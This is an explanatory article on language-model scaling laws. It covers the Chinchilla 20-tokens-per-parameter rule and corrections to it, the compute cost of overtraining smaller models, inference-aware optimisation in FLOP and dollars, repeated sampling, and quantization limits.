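# Inference-Aware Scaling Laws and Overtrained Small Language Models

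## What is an overtrained model, and how much extra training does a smaller model need?

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long, from the text before it. Its scale is described by the number of parameters (N), which are the values adjusted during training, and the number of tokens it is trained on (D). The model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Increasing either N or D lowers the loss, so a developer can reach the same loss with a larger model trained on less text or a smaller model trained on more.

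The two routes require different amounts of compute, which engineers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, while using it takes about 2N per token. The smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, however much its training took.

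For any training budget, one split between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put this compute-optimal split at about 20 tokens per parameter. People often call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the DeepMind team trained to test it. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) describes the common usage, in which models above the optimal ratio are overtrained and models below it are undertrained. Meta's Llama 3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, is heavily overtrained. Overtraining is usually deliberate. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) defines it as a sub-optimal use of training compute that yields a model with fewer parameters and a lower running cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter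 is optimal only for the loss at a fixed training budget.

Overtraining also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised quirks of its training examples, so its error on new text rises while its error on the training text keeps falling. This usually takes many passes over the same text. The Chinchilla analysis assumes a single pass, in which nearly every token is new to the model, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that the training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. A model overtrained in a single pass is still improving, although the same compute would have given a larger model a lower loss. A model can become both overtrained and overfitted if its developer runs out of new text and starts repeating it.

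The parameter count N is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token passes through only some of the model's blocks. The parameters used for one token are the active parameters, and all those stored are the total parameters. The computation per token depends on the active count, while the memory needed depends on the total. A model with 10 billion active and 100 billion total parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, has a ratio of 1,000 tokens per active parameter, or 100 per parameter if all are counted. The Chinchilla formula describes dense models, where the two counts are the same.

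### Where the figure of 20 comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one method, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size for every budget, because small models lacked capacity and large ones used up the budget before they had seen enough text. In another method, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training curves. They then extrapolated both results to the budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The first method gave an optimum of 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the second gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. They went on to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on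 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. With the same compute as Gopher, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Their remaining method fits a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and no model can go below it because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

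To find the compute-optimal split, hold the budget C = 6ND fixed, so that D = C/(6N), and put this into the formula. The loss now depends on N alone. Enlarging the model shrinks the size penalty but leaves fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the compute-optimal point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss as much as the matching 1% cut in data would raise it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal ratio of data to parameters, D/N, changes with the compute budget as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). When the two exponents are equal, the ratio is a constant, (B/A)^(1/α). With exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The theoretical analysis in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts both exponents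 at one third, so the ratio again depends only on A and B.

The coefficients that the DeepMind team published do not, in fact, give 20. Their own projections from the fitted formula run from 23 tokens per parameter for a 400-million-parameter model to more than 140 for one with 10 trillion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, then fitted the same formula to 240 of them. The published exponents had lost too many digits to rounding. The original optimiser had also stopped early, because it averaged the errors across runs where it should have summed them, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. The new fit was

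L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At Gopher's budget, this gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to DeepMind's Chinchilla. By the same equation, Gopher had too little training data for its size. Its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, while Chinchilla's are both near 0.08 and add up to less.

### How firm is it?

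The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods, which is good evidence for a value around 20 tokens per parameter at the scales DeepMind tested. The uncertainty grows quickly at larger scales. At 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times Gopher's budget, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40. They also left out five runs with very little data that the formula could not match. With those runs included, the central estimate is 25.6.

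Schaeffer and colleagues tested another possible source of error, the parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper, which differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They refit the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They also deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the optimal ratio but kept it the same across compute budgets, whereas adding a constant to every count made the ratio drift as budgets grew. The refits ease concern about errors in the counts, but they provide little evidence about other data or architectures because they all use the same DeepMind runs.

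Twenty tokens per parameter is best treated as a good reference point for one well-studied recipe, because the best ratio depends on the tokenizer and the data, and estimates of it depend on the formula used. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token changes D without changing the text, and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the optimal ratio stays nearly constant when measured in bytes of text per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese lab DeepSeek in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. In *Skaling* (2026), a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues change the formula so that model size and data interact, by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. Their optimal ratio differs increasingly from the standard formula's with scale, by a factor of a hundred at frontier budgets, and follows the measured trend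 more closely.

### The price of a smaller model

Suppose a developer wants the loss of a compute-optimal model but only half its size. How much more text does that take? Harm de Vries, a machine-learning researcher, worked this out from the Chinchilla formula in a 2023 blog post, *Go smol or go home*. Multiply the optimal model size by k_N and the optimal data by k_D, and require the loss to stay the same:

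A/(k_N·N)^α + B/(k_D·D)^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

E appears on both sides and cancels. The balance condition fixes the size penalty at β/α times the data penalty, so dividing through by the data penalty removes A, B, N and D as well. What remains is

k_D^(−β) = 1 + (β/α)(1 − k_N^(−α))

Training compute is proportional to N times D, so it changes by the factor k_N·k_D. The only constants left in the equation are the two exponents, so the trade-off is the same for every training budget and does not depend on whether the optimum is 15 or 25 tokens per parameter.

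De Vries used α = 0.336 and β = 0.283, adjusted slightly from the published values to undo their rounding. For a model half the size, k_N^(−α) is 1.262 and the right-hand side is 0.779. Solving for k_D shows that the model needs 2.4 times the data, which takes 21% more compute. A model 30% of the size needs 6.9 times the data and about twice the compute.

These exponents come from the faulty fit. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the model's size takes 2.5 times the data and 26% more compute. For Chinchilla, that would mean 35 billion parameters and about 3.5 trillion tokens. The table compares the two versions. Its last column uses the corrected exponents and starts from an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter.

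| Size relative to optimal | Data (de Vries's exponents) | Compute (de Vries's exponents) | Data (corrected exponents) | Compute (corrected exponents) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4× | 1.03× | 1.4× | 1.03× | 37 |
| 50% | 2.4× | 1.21× | 2.5× | 1.26× | 100 |
| 30% | 6.9× | 2.1× | 8.7× | 2.6× | 580 |
| 25% | 12× | 2.9× | 18× | 4.5× | 1,400 |
| 20% | 26× | 5.3× | 70× | 14× | 7,000 |

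The first reductions in size need almost no extra training compute, because the curve of compute against model size is nearly flat around its minimum. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported this before Chinchilla, using an earlier formula. It found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most about 20% more compute, and noted that a smaller model saves on inference. The exact increase depends on the kind of model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) applied the same method to models built to withstand adversarial attacks and found that halving the size required only about 10% more compute.

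Multiples of the training data are easy to confuse with multiples of the tokens-per-parameter ratio. A half-size model trained on 2.5 times the data has five times the tokens per parameter. The blog Educating Silicon, which recomputed de Vries's table with the corrected exponents, confuses the two for Llama 3 70B. That model has about ten times the Chinchilla ratio, but the post uses the table entry for ten times the data. It therefore concludes that the model is about 27% of the optimal size for its loss and took three times the compute. The correct entry in the same table is four times the data at 40% of the size, which gives the tenfold ratio and about 60% extra compute.

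Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on inference demand, the total number of tokens the model will process and generate for its users. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes this demand in the optimisation.

### The critical size and the floor

De Vries called about 30% of the optimal model size the "critical" size. Around that point, training takes twice as much compute as at the optimal size, and shrinking the model further takes much more. The curve has no special feature there, and de Vries warned against treating it as a hard threshold. With the corrected exponents, compute doubles a little earlier, at about 34%.

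The formula does contain a hard limit, much further down. However much text a small model sees, its size penalty stays. As D grows without end the loss approaches E + A/N^α, and if that is still above the target, no amount of data will close the gap. In the trade-off equation this happens when the right-hand side reaches zero, at

k_N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With de Vries's exponents, the smallest model size that can reach the same loss is just under 10% of the optimal size. With the corrected exponents, it is about 15%, so a model would need a little over 10 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss, even with unlimited text of the same kind.

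People often confuse the critical model size with the floor, the size below which no number of tokens is enough to reach a given loss. De Vries's post encourages this by also calling the critical size the minimum capacity for a given loss. *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* (Sardana, Portes and Doubov) uses "critical model size" for a postulated limit that is actually the floor. As evidence against that limit, the paper presents runs in which loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Such runs cannot rule out a floor, because loss can keep falling indefinitely while leveling off above the target.

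The floor on model size is much less certain than the extra compute needed to halve a model. Educating Silicon calculates that a model at 15% of the optimal size needs almost 600,000 times the compute, using exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37, but the unrounded exponents give about 10,000 times. Few experiments cover models this far below the optimal size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that 13 of 24 published scaling-law designs don't span enough different ratios to support extrapolation. Sardana and colleagues found that fits made only at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ones.

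The floor would remain under the interacting formula from Videau and colleagues, which raises the summed penalties to a power. This does not change the condition for equal loss, so de Vries's equation still holds with the newly fitted exponents. Their measurements imply a power below 1, so the exponents inside the sum must be larger to produce the same overall decline in loss. Larger exponents raise the floor, so the true limit for a fixed recipe may well lie above 15%. Better data or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, changes the recipe and therefore the constants.

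## How does expected use change the best model size?

A smaller model needs extra training only once, while the saving recurs with every token it reads or writes. Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle, then at MosaicML, worked out in 2023 how to weigh one against the other, and Sardana and colleagues extended the analysis in 2024. They hold the loss fixed at a target and look for the model that reaches it with the least lifetime compute:

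6·N·D_train + 2·N·D_inference

The Chinchilla analysis works the other way round, fixing the training compute and minimising the loss. With use included, the best model satisfies

α·A/N^α = (β·B/D_train^β) · (1 + D_inference/(3·D_train))

The bracket equals lifetime compute divided by training compute. Training on 1% more text increases only the training compute by 1%, whereas making the model 1% larger increases both training and inference compute by 1%. Extra parameters are therefore worth adding only if they lower the loss by correspondingly more than extra text would. With no inference, the bracket is 1, which gives the Chinchilla balance.

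A developer who starts from a target loss and a demand forecast has to solve this numerically. Substituting the condition into the loss formula gives an equation with D_train raised to two different fractional powers, which has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues use Newton's method. The calculation is easier if the developer starts from the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens, because the bracket is then a known number. The table below uses this second method with the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, starting from an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter. The last column compares each model with a compute-optimal one that has the same loss and serves the same demand.

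| Inference tokens per training token | Model size relative to optimal | Training data relative to optimal | Tokens per parameter | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1× | 20 | 0% |
| 1 | 69% | 1.5× | 45 | 7% |
| 3 | 45% | 3.1× | 140 | 32% |
| 10 | 26% | 15× | 1,200 | 67% |

In one example, Sardana and colleagues look for the best way to match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, given an expected demand of 5 trillion inference tokens. With their constants, the 30B model needs 1.56 trillion training tokens, or 52 per parameter. Training takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and inference takes 3.0 × 10^23. The model that matches its quality with the least total compute has 16.4 billion parameters and trains on 3.27 trillion tokens, about 200 per parameter. Training compute rises to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but inference compute falls to 1.6 × 10^23, so the total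 is 16% lower.

The starting ratio of 52 comes from the original Chinchilla exponents. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal 30B model trains on about 19 tokens per parameter. For the same 5 trillion tokens of use, the best replacement has 13.7 billion parameters, trains on 1.7 trillion tokens (about 126 per parameter), and saves 31% of lifetime compute. The saving is larger because the 30B model trains on less text, so use accounts for more of its total compute.

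### From FLOP to dollars

Sardana and colleagues minimise cost in dollars as well as FLOP, because each operation costs more when a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. They assume that chips run at 50% of their peak arithmetic speed when training or reading prompts, but at 1% when generating text. A model generates one token at a time, so with few simultaneous users the chip mostly waits for parameters to arrive from memory. They also assume that each request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, the averages in a collection of a million chatbot conversations. Training runs on Nvidia A100 chips at $1.50 an hour. For inference, the model is quantized to eight bits and runs on a version of the A100 with less memory, at $1.10 an hour.

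At those prices, generating a token costs about six times as much as training on one, although it takes a third of the FLOP. Reading an input token costs about an eighth as much as training on one. This has a large effect on the best model size. At 2 trillion inference tokens, a 70B Chinchilla-style model uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the model of equal quality that uses the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest. At the quality of the 30B model, a 16B model becomes the cheapest choice at about 430 billion inference tokens, whereas minimising FLOP favours a model of that size only at 5 trillion.

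The next table combines their results for both aims, since the demand in each row is the same.

| Chinchilla-style model | Inference tokens | Least compute | Saving | Least cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B on 27.4B tokens | 50B | 633M on 46.8B | 9.1% | 327M on 152B | 50% |
| 7B on 276B | 200B | 5.4B on 367B | 2.6% | 2.9B on 929B | 34% |
| 13B on 577B | 1T | 8.32B on 967B | 8.5% | 4.30B on 3.1T | 49% |
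| 30B on 1.56T | 5T | 16.4B on 3.27T | 16% | 8.58B on 12.1T | 58% |
| 70B on 4.26T | 10T | 41.6B on 7.92T | 12% | 21.5B on 27T | 54% |

The published tables misprint the 633M model as "6.33M" and the 4.30B model as "430B"; both are corrected here. The cheapest models are trained on 320 to 1,400 tokens per parameter, well outside the range of most of the runs used to fit the constants. Fits to ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios, so the dollar savings are probably somewhat too high.

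### Forecasting demand

A developer has to choose a model's size before training, when demand for the model is still hard to predict. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that worldwide token demand is growing roughly tenfold a year, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. Any one model's share of that demand is even harder to predict.

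A bad forecast wastes only a moderate amount of compute. Suppose a developer expects a model to process 5 trillion tokens in use and chooses the 13.7B model using the corrected constants. If the model processes only 0.5 trillion, it will use about 20% more lifetime compute than the ideal model for that demand. If it processes 50 trillion, it will use about 30% more than the ideal, while a 30B compute-optimal model would use more than two and a half times the ideal amount.

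Sardana and colleagues also assume that models of equal quality attract equal demand whatever their size. They acknowledge that a smaller model may attract more because it answers faster. This would make the best model size even smaller, as long as the extra use is worth serving.

### What a token costs in 2026

The assumption that the cost of each inference token is proportional to N holds up less well now that people use models differently. In Sardana and colleagues' typical request, three quarters of the tokens are output. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, about 98% of the tokens for leading models in 2026 are input. Much of this input comes from software agents, which resend a long history of documents and earlier steps with each request.

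Most of that input is also cached, meaning that the provider reuses the results of processing the same text earlier. Cached tokens make up perhaps 80% to 95% of input, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for them. If the share is 90%, a hundred tokens of traffic include about ten uncached input tokens and two output tokens. Under Sardana and colleagues' prices, and treating cached tokens as free, this traffic costs about one thirty-fifth as much per token as their own mix. A developer who counts all tokens alike, without separating uncached input, cached input and output, will therefore greatly overstate the case for a small model.

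The 1% utilisation figure is also too low for a large service, which can load the parameters once to generate text for hundreds of users at the same time. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters and a trillion in total. Its estimate, calibrated against real measurements, is that the rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second and reads eight input tokens for each. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, this uses about a third of the rack's peak arithmetic capacity. If generation ran at 30% utilisation in the 2023 cost model, an output token would cost about a fifth as much as a training token, instead of six times as much. The large gap between the FLOP and dollar results therefore depends mainly on the assumed utilisation.

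Long contexts make output more expensive again. To write each new token, a model has to read its key-value cache, which stores data about all the preceding text. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes about 0.28 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens of context, and so about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. The parameters take 500 gigabytes, but one read of them serves all the users in a batch, while each user's cache has to be read separately. Beyond about 110 simultaneous users with 128,000-token contexts, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters.

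Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Much of this fortyfold drop occurs because the chips must process sixteen times as much input for each output token, and the estimate assumes that none of it is cached. The total number of tokens processed per second, counting both input and output, falls to a little over a third.

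These costs make serving more expensive but don't necessarily favour a smaller model, because only the part of the serving cost that shrinks with N belongs in the optimality condition. The size of the context store depends heavily on the model's attention design. Llama 3 405B stores about 260 kilobytes per token at eight-bit precision, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, stores about 5 kilobytes. If the store grew with the square root of N, halving the model would cut the cost of reading context by only 29%, and that cost would count at half weight in the condition. A better attention design can save far more than that. Chips also change the calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

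### Should training and inference cost about the same?

Overtraining is one of several ways to exchange training compute for inference compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared five of them in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* builds on their results. Raising the ratio of data to parameters can cut inference compute by about a factor of 5, but takes about 16 times the training compute. That is close to the corrected version of de Vries's curve, in which a model a fifth of the optimal size takes 14 times the compute. Where answers are easy to check, as with code that has automatic tests, drawing many answers from a model and checking them can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 in exchange for a million times the inference compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to cut either training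 or inference compute by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this rule of thumb against reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. The essay gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. They also count tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. The result supports the rule only loosely because it compares the best models from different developers, not matched pairs. The tradeoff also varies by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific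 programming, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on the agent test tau2-bench the smaller one gained more.

Epoch AI concludes from the rule that a lab's training and inference budgets will be very different only if the tradeoff between them is very uneven. Suppose a lab spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it can multiply training by ten and divide inference by ten at the same quality, it will spend 10 on each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training gets a share α/(α + β).

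Sardana and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer for overtraining alone. Inference and training use equal compute when a model processes three inference tokens for each training token, and the best ratio is then about 140 training tokens per parameter. At ten inference tokens per training token, inference takes only 3.3 times as much compute as training, although total demand is about 16 times as high as in the equal case for the same model quality. As demand grows, the developer does better to train a smaller model for longer, which keeps the two compute budgets within the same order of magnitude over a wide range of demand. This stops working once shrinking the model further takes too much extra training compute. Epoch AI says its conclusion is most likely to be wrong because the known trade-offs have been exhausted in this way.

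Actual spending fits the argument but tests it only weakly. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The training figure appears to cover all research, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) likewise says that most of the company's compute expenses that year went to research and training. That cost includes experiments and abandoned runs, whereas the formula counts only the training of the model that people use.

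### When a model gets several attempts

In Sardana and colleagues' problem, inference is purely a cost. A developer can also spend inference compute to get better answers, for instance by asking the model the same question many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, build this into what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They set two separate limits:

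6·N·D ≤ C_train and 2·N·k ≤ C_inference

Here k is the number of samples, and C_inference is a budget for each token served, which does not depend on how many users the model has over its lifetime. A model half the size can generate twice as many samples within this budget. The measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

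Averages over a whole test need more care because questions differ in difficulty. If a model solves half the questions 20% of the time and the rest never, its average is still 10%, but ten attempts give only 45%. One version of the law models this spread in difficulty directly. The other adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla loss formula. Since the number of attempts, k, equals C_inference/(2N), a larger model gets fewer attempts for the same inference compute, which increases this term.

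Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using eight simple tasks, four of them synthetic. Both predict that the best models are much smaller and more heavily overtrained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. In the measured results, with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 per token for inference, the best overtrained model beat the Chinchilla-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter scored 49.9% with 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter scored 27.3% with two attempts.

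Some of the other comparisons make overtraining look better than it is. On five tasks the "Chinchilla-optimal" model has 901 million parameters, so at this budget it gets only about 5 training tokens per parameter. Several scores are also close to zero, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The team also fitted the laws to 85 ordinary checkpoints and used them to predict the performance of the 21 overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the accuracy version, and both predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved. Fine-tuning the models on three of the tasks reduced the recommended overtraining a little, but the small models still performed better.

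The forecasts for large models are much less secure because they extend to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments. The inference formula also leaves out the cost of reading long contexts, and Roberts and colleagues list more realistic inference costs as future work. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. A programmer with good tests can find the one program that works among 27, but a user with 27 conflicting answers to a medical question still has to choose among them.

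## Do models keep improving at hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter?

Loss keeps falling far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, but each additional token helps less, and quantization or fine-tuning can cancel part of the gain. DeepMind fitted its loss formula almost entirely to runs below about 100 tokens per parameter, so the case for heavy overtraining depends on later experiments at higher ratios.

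### Predicting long runs from short ones

Samir Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. Most had between 11 million and 411 million parameters and were trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used three collections of web text to check that the pattern did not depend on any one of them.

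They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of training compute C and the token-to-parameter ratio M, assuming that α and β are equal. Because C = 6ND and D = MN, a model has √(C/6M) parameters and trains on √(CM/6) tokens. Putting these into the formula gives

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η)

Here η is half of α, and a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^η. The first term in the bracket is the size penalty, which grows with M because a more overtrained model is smaller for the same compute. The second is the data penalty, which shrinks. Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

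log(L − E) = log(aM^η + bM^(−η)) − η·log C

On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −η. The ratio M affects only the line's height, so models trained at different ratios fall on parallel lines. Gadre and colleagues found parallel lines on all three datasets, and Sardana and colleagues found nearly parallel ones between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter.

This matches de Vries's result that shrinking a model by a given factor multiplies the compute it needs by the same amount at every budget. With α at 0.35 and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained at 640 tokens per parameter has a reducible loss (the loss above E) 19% higher than a compute-optimal model with the same budget, and it needs 2.7 times the compute to match that model's loss.

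This regularity lets researchers predict the loss of long training runs from much smaller ones. Gadre's team fitted the law to five models: four of different sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest again at 320. From these they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a ratio of 640. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together, and the prediction was off by 0.7%. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, about four fifths of such a model's loss is irreducible, so an error of 0.7% of the total would be about 4% of the loss that training can reduce. However, for models trained on filtered English text, the predicted loss on computer code was often off by a wide margin.

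### From loss to benchmark scores

Users care about correct answers more than loss, so the team added a second formula for the average error on 17 benchmarks:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

At high loss the exponential is close to zero and the error stays near ε, roughly the error of a model that guesses. As loss falls, the exponential grows and the error drops. Chaining the two formulas predicts benchmark error from compute and the ratio. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter on one of the datasets, the predicted average error was within 0.05% of the true value, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter overtrained model it was within 3.6%. Predicting benchmark error requires fitting to runs that use more compute. Without a 1.4-billion-parameter model among the fitted runs, the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%.

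Single benchmarks were much less predictable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. Loss changes smoothly, but a benchmark counts each answer as right or wrong. A small model may guess on a task until its loss falls below some threshold and then improve quickly, and runs that haven't reached the threshold give little sign of where it is. Averaging over many tasks smooths out these jumps, because they happen at different losses, and lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The 17 tasks were also ones on which at least one 154-million-parameter model already beat chance by ten points, which favours smooth trends.

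### Ten thousand tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. The 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and its loss was still falling. The larger models stopped at 1,000 tokens per parameter or below, so the results above 1,000 come from a single small size. Average benchmark scores improved as loss fell.

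The improvement was slower than ordinary runs suggest. Sardana's team fitted the Chinchilla formula first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to progressively longer ones:

| Runs included | α | β | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.2 | 26.0 | 0.17 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.1 | 35.8 | 0.95 |
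| All, up to 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.7 | 138.9 | 1.45 |

For a 150-million-parameter model, the first fit predicts that going from 20 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.84. The last fit predicts about 0.57, so extrapolating from ordinary runs overstates the benefit by roughly half. These figures are uncertain because the published coefficients are rounded and none of the fits matched the longest 150-million-parameter runs well. The constants also vary so much from row to row that the formula may be too rigid for such a wide range of ratios.

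These runs don't settle whether a model's size sets a lower limit on its loss, because the Chinchilla formula, which includes such a limit, also predicts falling loss at this point. With the corrected constants, it predicts that doubling the training text of a 150-million-parameter model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter still lowers its loss by 0.02. At 10,000, the model should match a compute-optimal one with about 770 million parameters. With unlimited text, it should approach but never pass a compute-optimal one with about a billion. Testing whether the small model's loss can drop below that limit requires a direct comparison with larger models trained on the same data.

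### Does quantization undo the gain?

Most developers quantize a model before serving it, rounding each parameter to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much loss this adds. They trained 465 models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, reaching almost 900 tokens per parameter. For models trained at 16 bits and rounded afterwards to P bits, the added loss followed

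δ = C_T · (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) · e^(−P/γ)

The fitted values of γ_D, γ_N and γ are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.59, and C_T is a constant. Doubling the training data therefore increases the damage by 42%, while removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4, the same increase as training on about 28 times the data.

The quantized model's loss is the Chinchilla loss plus δ. As training continues, the data penalty B/D^β falls more and more slowly while δ keeps rising. Eventually each additional token raises δ by more than it lowers the data penalty, and further training makes the quantized model worse even though the original is still improving. Kumar's team saw this happen in their smallest models at the lowest precisions. They suggest that training on more text packs more information into each parameter, so the same rounding destroys more of it.

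That turning point depends largely on precision. In the fitted law, each extra bit multiplies the amount of data needed to reach it by about 5.4, so going from four bits to eight multiplies that amount by about 850. Kumar and colleagues conclude that harm at eight bits would take an unreasonable amount of data, but that at ratios far above 1,000 tokens per parameter, the damage becomes noticeable around five bits and dominates below that. The eight-bit serving assumed in Sardana's dollar estimates is therefore fairly safe. A developer who wants both a very small model and three- or four-bit parameters has more reason to worry, because each saving makes the other harder to achieve.

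In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute that the data is the cause and point instead to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run to reduce the model's loss. To separate its effect from that of data, they measured quantization error at hundreds of points during the training of openly documented models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

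The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. Its quantization error rose early, stayed roughly flat to more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, then jumped when the learning rate fell. In the team's own experiments, 160-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens ended with similar quantization error, provided that the learning rate stayed constant before it was lowered.

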